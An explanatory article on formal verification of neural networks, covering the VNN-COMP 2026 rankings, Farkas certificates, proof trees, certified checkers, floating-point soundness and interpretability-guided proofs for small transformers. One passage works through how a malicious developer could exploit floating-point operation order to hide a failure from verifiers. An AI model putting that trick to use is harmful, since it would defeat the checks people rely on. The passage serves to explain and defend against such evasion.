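Verification tools compete every year in VNN-COMP, whose organisers run them all on machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the 13 tools in the July 2026 edition. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

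α,β-CROWN came first. It settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck followed with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months. PyRAT and NeuralSAT each settled nearly 80%.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | the ten properties from 2017 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
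| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | same class for a box around a sentence and its rewordings | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | local robustness | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | local robustness | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | local robustness, from one pixel to all | about 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

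Verification has become much faster since 2017. That year, Reluplex proved the first collision-avoidance property for 41 of 45 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. In 2026, three tools settled every collision-avoidance instance within the time limit of just under two minutes, often in a few seconds.

Much of that progress comes from branching. SuperSimple, a baseline entry, searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. It proved 544 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On the CIFAR-100 networks, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127, but the designers of that benchmark had removed the instances that plain CROWN could handle.

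Such choices make the overall figure of 94% hard to interpret. Proposers select the instances and set the time limits, and almost a third of the instances are sentence classifiers, so the figure does not give the chance that a verifier will settle a question about a new network. In the sentence instances, a language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the theorem covers only the tiny classifier that takes that list as input.

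Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of the VGG16 instances and only 62% of the transformer instances. Some of the VGG16 properties let just one pixel vary, which leaves most neurons stable. The transformers have only two or three layers, and the designers simplified them to make verification feasible, but the designers also removed the instances that were easy to prove or refute.

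Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This result deserves caution because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the designers had removed almost every instance with a known counterexample, so a false claim of proof could easily go unnoticed.

More time helps only up to a point. A separate test of α,β-CROWN used image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easier to verify, and allowed 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties. The tool still timed out on 5% of the properties. Widening one type of network raised its timeout rate from 6.6% to 14.3%.

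How hard a network is to verify also depends on how its weights express the function it computes. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same outputs. This doesn't change whether a property is true or whether a description of what the network computes is correct, but it gives verifiers more cases to check. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances of a benchmark that included such rewritten networks. PyRAT, which had settled every instance of the original collision-avoidance benchmark, settled 78% of this one.

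## From a verifier's answer to a proof that others can check

Anyone can confirm a verifier's counterexample by running the network on that input. But when a verifier reports that a property holds, it often gives no evidence beyond the word "verified", so users have to trust a large, heavily optimised program. Such programs make mistakes, and one tool gave ten wrong answers in the 2026 competition. A competition catches a false "verified" only if another tool finds a counterexample.

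Proving the verifier itself correct would remove the doubt, but Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, consider this close to infeasible for a mature tool. Instead, the verifier can write out a certificate, which is data that a much simpler program, the checker, can use to confirm the result without repeating the search.

### Adding inequalities until they contradict each other

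In the two-input network, let a be the neuron's activation, so that the output is a + y. Suppose some input makes the output 1.01 or more. If x − y is at least 0, then a = x − y, and these three inequalities must all hold:

x ≤ 1
a − x + y ≤ 0
−a − y ≤ −1.01

Adding them cancels every variable on the left and leaves 0 ≤ −0.01, which is false. No such input exists in this case. In the other case a is 0, and the inequalities are

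a ≤ 0
y ≤ 1
−a − y ≤ −1.01

They also add up to 0 ≤ −0.01. The certificate for each case is a list of multipliers, one for each inequality, and here every multiplier is 1.

This is a Farkas certificate. For a general system of inequalities Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables, it is a list of multipliers λ with

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0, λᵀb < 0.

The multipliers can't be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The second condition makes the variables cancel, and the third makes the right-hand side negative. A checker only has to multiply, add and compare. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, so a verifier can always produce a certificate for a case it has correctly ruled out.

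These two certificates rule out outputs of 1.01 or more, but not an output of 1.005. Gokavarapu uses a related certificate to prove a limit directly. In each of the two cases, adding only the first two inequalities gives a + y ≤ 1, which is the exact property. The multipliers can also be fractions. Without splitting into cases, the verifier has the linear bound a ≤ (x − y + 1)/2. Adding half of x ≤ 1 and half of y ≤ 1 to this bound gives a + y ≤ 1.5, the same limit that linear bounds gave before.

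A certificate is specific to one set of weights. If the weight on x changes to 1.01, the second inequality of the first case becomes a − 1.01x + y ≤ 0. With the old multipliers, −0.01x remains on the left, and the checker rejects the certificate. Using a multiplier of 1.01 for x ≤ 1 makes the x terms cancel again, but the proved limit is then 1.01.

### Proof trees

A verifier that splits a problem into cases needs a certificate for every case and evidence that the cases cover everything. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) arranges this evidence as a tree. The root holds the network's constraints and the negated property. Each branch point splits one neuron into its two cases, and each leaf holds a Farkas certificate.

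The checker confirms that the root matches the original question and that each branching covers both cases of a neuron. It then tests each leaf against the constraints collected on the way down. Some steps depend on how a ReLU works and can't be derived just by adding inequalities. For example, if a neuron's activation is at most 5, its input must be at most 5 too. The proof records each such step as a lemma, and the checker accepts it only if it follows a rule from a fixed list.

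The order of splitting affects the size of the tree. The three-number network computes m = ReLU(x − y) + y and then outputs ReLU(m − w) + w. If the verifier splits the first neuron and then the second, it needs four leaves. If it splits the second neuron first, one case outputs w, which is at most 1, so that branch is finished. The other case outputs m, and splitting the first neuron finishes the proof with three leaves in total. In a chain of ten such neurons, starting from the last neuron takes 11 leaves, while starting from the first takes 1,024. Gokavarapu proposes a rule that would also help when starting from the first neuron. Once both cases of that neuron give m ≤ 1, the checker could accept m ≤ 1 as a lemma at the parent, and later steps would no longer need the split.

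No known format keeps every proof short. A counterexample to a property is always short, but Isac and colleagues point out that if every property that holds had a short certificate, then NP would equal coNP, which is unproven and may be false.

### Certificates from Marabou

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou and ran it on 180 questions about the collision-avoidance networks. Marabou reported that 113 of them had no counterexample. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than the search.

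The proof trees had over 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected the certificates at 77 of them, which affected 16 of the 113 questions. Rounding during the search probably caused these errors. Isac and colleagues needed to redo only those 77 cases, which they gave to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic. The solver proved each one in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers had been right even though some of its certificates were wrong.

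Memory is a bigger obstacle. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), the standard proof-producing version of Marabou exhausted its 16 GB of memory on 57 of 180 collision-avoidance questions. An average proof contained about 302,000 vectors of multipliers, including those for lemmas and leaves.

Many of the lemmas turned out to be unnecessary. The new method works backwards from each leaf, finds the lemmas used in that leaf's contradiction, and deletes the rest. It can also drop a lemma if the contradiction still holds without it. In one small example, the inequalities add up to 0 ≤ −2 with the lemma and 0 ≤ −1 without it, both of which are impossible. On questions that all versions solved, the method cut the average proof to about 53,000 vectors and the average checking time from 66 seconds to 8, but verification took 11% longer.

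Deleting only the unused lemmas prevented every memory failure. Marabou then settled 151 of the 180 questions instead of 123, and the other 29 reached the five-hour time limit. In the 2026 competition, by contrast, the best tools settled all 186 collision-avoidance instances within two minutes each. The machines and the sets of questions differ, but the gap suggests that verification is still much slower when users want a certificate.

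The largest networks in these tests were image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons. Checking the original proofs took 1,633 seconds on average, longer than the 1,278 seconds that verification took. Minimising the proofs reduced the checking time to 266 seconds but raised the verification time to 1,583.

The proofs also leave out part of Marabou's work. In the 2022 experiments, Marabou simplified each question before it began recording the proof, and Isac and colleagues turned off several other components that could not yet produce proofs of their steps. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a proof mode that still supports only some of the tool's features.

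### Better checkers and smaller networks

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic, so it could accept a bad certificate. Desmartin and colleagues therefore built another checker, Imarabou, which uses exact arithmetic. They wrote it in Imandra, a programming language combined with a theorem prover, and proved that its central test is sound, meaning that any vector it accepts rules out every solution of the linear constraints. They also proved several facts about how it handles the tree, but have not yet proved the whole checker correct. Imarabou is more reliable than the C++ version, but it did not scale as well in their comparison.

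Gokavarapu's December 2025 design would apply exact checking to any suitable solver. The solver could search with rounded numbers as long as it exported its multipliers as fractions, which the checker would test exactly. Gokavarapu also proves that if a set of inequalities in d variables is contradictory, then some d + 1 or fewer of them already contradict each other. The two-input example has three variables (x, y and a), so the limit is four inequalities, and each case used three. The paper gives proofs, pseudocode and hand-worked examples, but no measurements on trained networks.

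Another way to shrink a proof is to simplify the network first. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes proofs with two parts. The first shows that the property holds for a smaller, simplified network, and the second shows that this network allows every output the original can produce.

CORA simplifies a network by replacing neurons that have similar ranges with an interval. Suppose two activations both lie between 0.2 and 0.3 and feed a later neuron with weights 1 and 2. Their combined contribution lies between 0.6 and 0.9, so that interval can replace both neurons. A proof must show that each replacement covers every possible value. If the simplified network is too imprecise to determine whether the property holds, the verifier restores some detail and tries again. Elboher and colleagues describe this as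 work in progress and leave the evaluation for later.

### Networks inside a proof assistant

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq, Isabelle or Agda, is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs, and a small core called the kernel checks every step. Two recent projects connect neural networks to proof assistants at different points.

TorchLean, the project of George and colleagues, defines the network in Lean and uses that one definition to run it, compute bounds and check certificates. Most verifiers instead analyse an exported copy of a network, and the conversion can change what it computes, for example by treating the edges of an image differently. A certificate can then be valid for the copy without proving the property for the original network. In TorchLean, outside tools such as α,β-CROWN can propose bounds, and the Lean checker recomputes the steps before accepting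 them. The intended theorem is that if the checker accepts a certificate, the property holds for the network as Lean defines it.

The tested cases are small. On 30 instances with networks that read handwritten digits, Lean's interval propagation proved none and its linear bounds proved six. An outside program running α-CROWN reported 13, but these count as TorchLean results only after Lean has checked the exported bounds. In another test, on a classifier with no hidden layers, the checker confirmed local robustness for 318 of 360 test images, taking 0.03 milliseconds per image.

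Even the Lean results on the 30 instances depend on more than the kernel. For speed, the program used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel has no definition of, so users must trust the software and hardware that carry out the arithmetic. TorchLean also includes an exact description of 32-bit arithmetic that can be used in Lean proofs, but running it is very slow. One stage of a search for a safe controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with the exact description.

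Vehicle, the system that Daggitt and colleagues used for the car in a crosswind, keeps the network's weights out of the proof. The proof assistant checks only the argument about the car, which holds for any controller with the required property. A solver such as Marabou checks whether the network has that property, and Vehicle passes the result to the proof assistant as an assumption. If the solver is wrong, the proof assistant can't detect the error, and the conclusion about the car may be false.

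Isabelle keeps this assumption as an explicit condition of the theorem, while Rocq and Imandra treat it as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. Daggitt and colleagues hope to import Marabou's certificates through the Imandra checker, which would replace the assumption with a checked result. For now, Vehicle supports a stronger conclusion about the whole system than TorchLean's examples do, but its evidence about the network is weaker.

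### Rounding in the network itself

An exact checker protects against rounding errors in the verifier, but not in the network. The network's specification may treat it as a function on real numbers, while the deployed program computes with a limited number of digits.

The result of a floating-point calculation can depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision. Just above 2⁵³, double-precision numbers are two apart, so adding 1 has no effect and the result is 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1.

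A malicious developer could use this to hide a failure. Let t = 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ and change the two-input network's output to

ReLU(x − y) + y + 1 − t.

In real arithmetic, t is 1 and the output never exceeds 1, so an exact checker would rightly accept a proof of that bound. On a computer that adds from left to right, t is 0 and the output can reach 2. The failure does not occur on a computer that does the subtraction first, so testing there would not reveal it.

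Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that numerical error can make a robustness claim false even after a verifier has declared it proved. The 2025 work by George and colleagues, which cites this result, concerns a subtler mistake. Some verifiers carefully control their own rounding, and so give correct bounds on the output in real arithmetic, but those bounds need not contain the output of the deployed program. George and colleagues built networks that react to features of the computer running them, such as the order and precision of its operations, and misled every verifier they tested.

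Developers can't always avoid this by specifying one order. *TAO* (2025) notes that deployed systems can give different results because software combines or schedules operations differently. Forcing every run to be identical slows the system and takes engineering effort. TAO instead accepts a range of results for each operation, based partly on mathematical limits and partly on errors observed in practice. This helps an outsider check that somebody ran a model honestly, but it doesn't prove that the model's outputs are safe.

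One remedy is to prove the property with room to spare. When a computer adds n numbers, the rounding error is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (|t₁| + … + |tₙ|),

where t₁ to tₙ are the numbers and u is the largest relative error of one addition, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. This limit holds for every order of addition. If a thousand terms have sizes that total 10, the error is at most about 0.0006. A verifier would also have to follow such errors through all the later layers. If the real-valued output stays below the safety limit by more than the total error, the deployed output is safe too.

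For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision, the formula gives a possible error of about 4, so a verifier that used it would not declare the altered network safe. However, it may also reject safe networks. The original two-input network's output can reach exactly 1, and adding any allowance for error puts the bound above 1, so this method could prove a limit of 1.000001 but not a limit of 1.

TorchLean supports proofs of this kind by treating each operation as an exact calculation followed by rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same gap for robustness certificates based on a limit on how fast a network's output can change. But a theorem about standard 32-bit arithmetic covers a deployed network only if its hardware and software follow that standard as the theorem assumes. TorchLean treats the behaviour of GPU code as a separate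 assumption.

### What users still have to trust

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to hold for the deployed system. It always includes the specification, and usually also includes the conversion of the network into constraints, the checker, the compiler and hardware used to run the checker, and the match between the analysed network and the deployed one.

| Approach | What the checker confirms | What users still have to trust | Status |
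|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou with its own checker | every split, lemma and leaf | initial simplification, the C++ checker and its rounding | tested on networks with up to 1,750 neurons |
| Imarabou | the same proof tree, with exact arithmetic | initial simplification, Imandra, the unproved parts of the checker | working checker with a proved core |
| Gokavarapu's certificates | multipliers written as fractions | the checker and the original constraints | theory and examples by hand |
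| Elboher and colleagues' two-part proofs | the simplified network and its link to the original | the checkers for both parts | proposal |
| TorchLean | bounds for a network defined in Lean | Lean, fast arithmetic, the match with deployed code | working system, small examples |
| Vehicle | the argument about the whole system | the solver's answer about the network | working system, a car and a medical device |

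The proof-tree approaches don't require trusting the search. The verifier can use untested shortcuts or unreliable arithmetic, and an AI system can write the verifier, as with Vibecheck in the 2026 competition. If the checker is sound, a mistake in the search can waste time or produce a certificate that fails the check, but it can't make a false property pass.

The same separation applies to AI systems that write Lean proofs. The kernel checks each step the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning. People still have to read the theorem statement, because an AI can prove something other than what they wanted.

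AI could do much of the work that now limits these projects. TorchLean needs definitions and proved bounding rules for more kinds of layer, and Imarabou needs a proof that its whole checker is correct. Each is a general result that, once proved, can be used for many networks.

A general theorem may establish that any valid proof tree is enough to prove a property, but a computer must still check the tree for this network, with its tens of thousands of vectors, and must check a new tree if retraining changes the weights. An AI might find a better order of splitting or a shorter argument, but some properties may have no short certificate.

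## Shortening a proof by using the network's algorithm

A proof by cases gets shorter when one case covers many inputs. Verifiers that work from the weights alone choose their cases by neuron or by input range. Gross and colleagues instead worked out what their networks were doing and used that knowledge to decide which inputs could share a case.

The networks that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 are very simple transformers, each with a single attention layer with one head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 weights. Each number is one token, and the network gives its answer at the last position. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of all possible lists. The networks' true accuracy averages 99.92%, and the accuracy that a shorter proof guarantees has to come close to that.

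### A program and a theorem

Each proof has two parts. One is a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a theorem, Q, about that program:

for every network M of this design, C(M) ≤ the accuracy of M.

Running C on a network M gives a bound b = C(M). The record of that run, together with Q, proves that the network's accuracy is at least b.

Q holds for any weights, including random ones, so retraining a network requires running C again but not proving anything new. Knowledge of the algorithm affects only the design of C. If a network turns out to work differently, the number C returns will be low but still correct. Gross and colleagues worked out the algorithm mainly by examining one network, then ran the same programs on all 151.

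The length of a proof is the amount of computation needed to check it. Q is short compared with even a small network's weights, so running C accounts for nearly all of the length. Gross and colleagues measure length by estimating the number of floating-point operations and by working out how that number grows with v, the number of possible tokens (here 64); k, the length of the list (4); and d, the length of the vectors inside the network (32). Time spent studying the network doesn't count towards the length. Tightness is the bound divided by the true accuracy, b/s, so a perfect bound has a tightness of 1.

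Two extreme proofs require no understanding of the network. In the null proof, C ignores the weights and returns 0. This bound is valid for every network and takes no work, but it is vacuous. In the brute-force proof, C runs the network on all 64⁴ lists and returns the fraction it gets right. This bound is exact but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

An easy intermediate option is to run the network on some of the lists and count all the others as failures. Gross described this to Filan as the baseline for a proof without understanding. Half the work proves an accuracy of about half, and the proven accuracy rises linearly with the work until it reaches the true accuracy. An explanation has shortened a proof only if the proof establishes a higher accuracy than this baseline for the same amount of work.

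### Attend to the largest number, then copy it

In interpretability research, the QK circuit is the set of weights that determine how much attention each token gets, and the OV circuit is the set that turn the attended tokens into a contribution to the logits. These networks have no MLP layer, so each circuit is a product of weight matrices that multiplies out to a 64-by-64 table.

Each row of the QK table represents a possible value of the query token, the last number in the list, where the network produces its answer. Each column represents a number the query token might attend to, and each entry is the attention score before the softmax. The rows are almost identical, and along each row the scores rise steadily, by an average of 1.24 each time the number increases by one. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by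 one. In the list 12, 30, 50, 47, the 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as the 47, and nearly 98% of the total.

In the OV table, each row is a number the network can attend to and each column is a possible answer. The largest entries lie on the diagonal, so attending to 50 raises the logit for 50, on average by about 22 more than the logits for other answers. So the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Three smaller tables cover everything else: the effect of position on attention, the effect of position on the logits, and the direct path, the skip connection that carries the last number straight to the output.

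A singular value decomposition measures how closely the QK table fits this simple description. It writes the table as a sum of simpler tables, each the product of a column and a row of numbers, and gives each simpler table a size, called its singular value. Across the 151 networks, the largest singular value of the QK table was about 7,800 and the next was about 13. In the simpler table with the largest singular value, the column is nearly constant, so the last number in the input hardly matters, and the entries in the row increase with the size of the number attended to.

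This is an excellent explanation by the usual standards of interpretability, but a proof also has to account for the piece of size 13 and everything smaller. Gross and colleagues describe their method as pessimal ablation. It replaces the unexplained part of a network with the values that hurt the network's performance most, rather than with zero or an average. For the network that outputs max(1.01x, y), explained as max(x, y), it would add the full 0.01 to every output. If the answer is still acceptable with these worst-case values, it will also be acceptable with the values the unexplained part actually produces.

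Finding the worst values separately for each list would take as long as brute force, so the proofs find them for whole groups of lists at once. To do this with little computation, they use a relaxation, which includes some combinations of values that no real list produces.

### Three numbers can stand for any list

Gross told Filan that he designed the proofs by fixing a length first. If a proof's length grows with v³, C can go through every combination of three tokens, but not every combination of four. For the three tokens, he chose the largest number in the list, the last number, and one other.

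To see why three are enough, take one wrong answer and let Δ be the amount by which its logit exceeds the logit of the correct answer. The network gets the list right if Δ is negative for every wrong answer. Suppose that a number t attracts attention q (the exponential of its score) and that attending to it favours the wrong answer over the right one by r, which is negative if it favours the right one. Leaving out the direct path and position, Δ is a weighted average over the list:

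Δ = (q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + q₃r₃ + q₄r₄) / (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄).

A weighted average can't exceed its largest value, but a proof that uses only that fact shows only that accuracy is at least 0%. Such a proof has to allow for all of the attention falling on the most harmful number and none on the largest one, which the network would never do. The proof also has to use the fact that the same numbers determine both the attention and its effect.

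Keep the largest number and the last number fixed, and let the other two be x and y. If the fixed numbers contribute A to the top of the fraction and B to the bottom, then

Δ(x, y) = (A + qₓrₓ + q_y r_y) / (B + qₓ + q_y).

Now compare two simpler lists, one with x in both places and one with y in both:

Δ(x, x) = (A + 2qₓrₓ) / (B + 2qₓ),
Δ(y, y) = (A + 2q_y r_y) / (B + 2q_y).

The numerators of Δ(x, x) and Δ(y, y) add up to twice the numerator of Δ(x, y), and their denominators add up to twice its denominator. When the denominators are positive, a fraction formed this way lies between the original two, so Δ(x, y) can't be larger than both.

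For example, let A = −80 and B = 8. Let x attract attention of 1 and favour the wrong answer by 20, and let y attract attention of 2 and favour it by 5. Then Δ(x, x) = −40/10 = −4, Δ(y, y) = −60/12 = −5, and Δ(x, y) = −50/11, or about −4.5.

If the network is right on 12, 12, 50, 47 and on 30, 30, 50, 47, it must also be right on 12, 30, 50, 47. Gross and colleagues call this property convexity, and they call lists like the first two, with at most three distinct numbers, pure sequences. The same arithmetic works with any number of free places, so checking lists with at most three distinct numbers is also enough when the lists are twenty numbers long.

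The real networks are slightly messier, because position has a small effect. Gross and colleagues prove a longer version of the result that allows for it, and this is where the proof starts taking worst cases:

- For the effect of position on attention, they show that the worst arrangement keeps equal numbers together once the positions are sorted by how much attention they attract. C then has to check only two arrangements.
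- For the effect of position on the logits, C assumes that all the attention falls on the most harmful position.
- C finds the wrong answer that the direct path helps most and, separately, the wrong answers that attention helps most, and adds the two effects even if the answers are different.

Each of these choices can make C reject a list that the network gets right, but none can make it accept one that the network gets wrong.

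C then counts the lists it has covered. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 47, and two of the first three places hold numbers below 50. If 48 of the 50 smaller numbers pass the test when the same number fills both places, then any two of those 48 pass together. There are three ways to choose the two places, so C can count 3 × 48² = 6,912 of the 7,500 such lists as correct.

There are about 179,000 such cases, compared with 16.8 million lists. Each case also takes much less computation than running the network, because C computes the five tables once and then looks up their entries. The cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. Brute force with the same number of operations would cover about four lists.

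Gross told Filan that the proof required only the insight that the network gets its answer by attending to a single token, and that the proof treats everything else as error. The proof doesn't use the fact that attention rises steadily with size, or that the QK table is close to a single simple pattern.

The advantage over brute force grows quickly with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues trained 604 more networks on variants of the task, including lists of five, ten and twenty numbers. The cubic proof gave average accuracy bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% for those lengths, in under two minutes. For lists of twenty, they estimate that brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. Gross's comparison in conversation with the training of GPT-4 was therefore far too low. Nobody can calculate the true accuracy at that length, but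 sampling puts it at about 99.5%, which is about 11 percentage points above the proven bound.

### Proofs shorter than cubic

A still shorter proof can't look at every combination of three numbers, so C has to ignore something. The details of the algorithm start to matter here, because the explanation indicates what C can safely ignore.

The proof can ignore the exact values of the smaller numbers when they are far enough below the largest. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, attending to the largest number usually favours the right answer by at least 7 logits over any other. Attending to a smaller number can favour some wrong answer by about 43. If that number is only one below the largest, it gets about a third as much attention, which reduces the 43 to about 13. This is still more than 7, so it matters which wrong answers the number favours. If the number is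 three below, the 43 shrinks to about 1, and it no longer matters which wrong answers the number favours.

C therefore uses a gap for each case. It tests all numbers at least that far below the largest together, combining the most harmful effect any of them has on the logits with the most attention any of them attracts. C counts a list as a failure if it contains a number inside the gap, which rules out about 7% of all lists for the network studied most closely.

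Finding good gaps in the obvious way takes longer than brute force, but that search isn't part of the proof. The proof contains only a table of gaps, which C checks. Q covers every possible table, so a badly chosen table weakens the bound without making it false.

C also has to add up effects that share a variable, and a second piece of knowledge helps with this. Suppose we want the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), where each variable has 64 possible values. Checking every combination requires 262,144 sums. Minimising f and g separately means reading only 8,192 entries, but it allows y to have different values in f and g.

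If f = y and g = −y + z, with y between 0 and 10 and z either 0.1 or −0.1, the y terms cancel in the sum, so f + g = z and is never below −0.1. Minimizing f and g separately gives a lower bound of only −10.1, because the smallest value of f is 0, at y = 0, and the smallest value of g is −10.1, at y = 10 and z = −0.1.

The "mean+diff" trick averages g over z, which here gives −y, and moves that average across to f:

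smallest f + g ≥ smallest (f + average of g) + smallest (g − average of g).

The first term is now the smallest value of y − y, which is 0. The second is the smallest value of z, which is −0.1. The bound of −0.1 is exact, and C still never has to handle all three variables together.

The inequality also holds if any other function of y replaces the average. The bound is tight only if g varies little with z, and if g varies a lot, it can be worse than the bound from minimising separately. In the transformers, z corresponds to the last number in the list, which has little influence on how much attention the largest number gets and has a weak direct path to the output. Averaging over it raised the mean bound from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about 2²¹ operations in both cases.

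### Approximating the attention table

The sub-cubic proof still multiplies out the whole QK table. The singular values suggest that a proof could avoid this by computing the dominant simple table exactly, using one column and one row of 64 numbers each, and bounding the rest.

Only differences between attention scores in the same row matter, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the result of softmax. For any table, two entries in a row differ by at most √2 times the table's largest singular value. For a remainder of size 13, that is about 18. The network divides its scores by √32, which reduces this to about 3.3. But increasing a number by one raises its score by only 1.24, so C can't rule out that 48 gets more attention than 50. With this bound on the remainder, the average proved accuracy is only 28.4%.

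Gross and colleagues get a better result by bounding the row differences directly. If the remainder is a product of two matrices, two entries in a row of the product differ by at most a weighted sum of the largest differences within each row of the second matrix. The weights are the absolute values of the entries in the corresponding row of the first matrix. Suppose the first matrix has the row (0.5, 0.5), and the second has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 4). The largest difference in each row of the second matrix is 2, so the bound is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The actual product is (2.5, 2.5), where the difference is 0, so the bound is loose, but C computes it without multiplying the matrices. In the real networks, this method brings the average proved accuracy back up to 67.5%.

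These choices and similar ones for the direct path give 100 sub-cubic programs, or 102 programs in total with brute force and the cubic proof. The table shows average results for lists of four numbers.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
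| Approximate attention table | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, using singular values only | 2²² | 28.4% | 2¹² |
| Approximate direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% | 2¹³ |
| The same, using singular values only | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |
| Approximate attention table, with no large products | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The bound of 0.0003% is about 57 lists out of 16.8 million. These are probably the lists that repeat a single number, which C handles separately. The direct path is weak, but this variant's bound on it is too loose to rule out the path changing the answer on any other list. The variant in the last row doesn't multiply out the large matrices behind the attention table, and its bound falls to 31.6% because the worst cases for several small remainders compound.

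At this size, proofs that approximate the tables take at least as many operations as the plain sub-cubic proof, and their bounds are worse. Their advantage is that the work grows more slowly, but only for part of the proof. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound the OV table without multiplying it out, so the total number of operations still grows with v²d.

The step from brute force to the cubic proof made the proof about four million times shorter and lost less than five percentage points. The next step made it only another 16 times shorter and lost 25 points. The resulting 70% is still far above the baseline. Brute force could not finish even one list with 2²¹ operations.

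### Does more understanding give a better proof?

To test this, Gross and colleagues measured how much understanding a proof uses by its unexplained dimensionality. This is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. A lower number means the explanation accounts for more.

The brute-force proof assumes no structure. It treats the network as a table that gives 64 logits for each of 64⁴ lists, which makes 64⁵, or 2³⁰, values. The network computes all of these from only 8,300 weights. The cubic proof assumes that the behaviour comes from the five tables. Three of these have 64 × 64 entries, and the two for position have 4 × 64, which makes 12,800 values, or about 2¹⁴. Replacing the QK table with one column and one row removes nearly 4,000 of these values.

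Shorter proofs leave fewer dimensions unexplained, but Gross and colleagues call the correlation only suggestive. Most of the correlation comes from the large drop in unexplained dimensions between the brute-force proof and the cubic proof. Among the sub-cubic proofs, the number of unexplained dimensions stays between 2¹² and 2¹³, while the proved accuracy ranges from almost nothing to 70%. The measure counts the values a proof has to look up, but not how much is lost by approximating the rest.

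The shorter proofs also have worse bounds, so across all 102 programs, more understanding goes with lower proved accuracy. Gross and colleagues attribute this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. A proof that relies more on an explanation discards more detail, some of which matters unless the explanation is exact. The useful comparison is between proofs of about the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the same trade-off to grade explanations, treating a tight bound as a sign of accuracy and a short proof as a sign of simplicity.

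For proofs of the same length, the evidence comes from differences between the 151 networks. All of them have a QK table dominated by one simple pattern, but some fit it better than others. Gross and colleagues measured the fit by dividing the largest singular value by the second largest, which gives about 620 on average. They then compared this ratio with the tightness of proofs that rely on the pattern. The trend was clearest for the proofs that bound the remainder by its singular value:

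tightness ≈ 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44, with R² = 0.41.

A network whose ratio is 100 higher therefore tends to have a bound about two percentage points tighter. Differences in the ratio account for 41% of the variation in tightness, and for 22% to 42% in the four other versions of the task.

This supports the claim that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds, but part of the trend is guaranteed because the proofs calculate their allowance for error from the size of the remainder, so a smaller remainder gives a tighter bound. The comparison also uses a single explanation that fits some networks better than others, so it doesn't test whether the method could choose between two explanations of the same network.

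### Limits of the experiment

A correct program for the task takes only one line, and Gross and colleagues say that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks. They chose the task to find out whether reasoning about a trained network could beat brute force at all. The cubic proof shows that it can, even for lists of twenty numbers, where brute force is infeasible.

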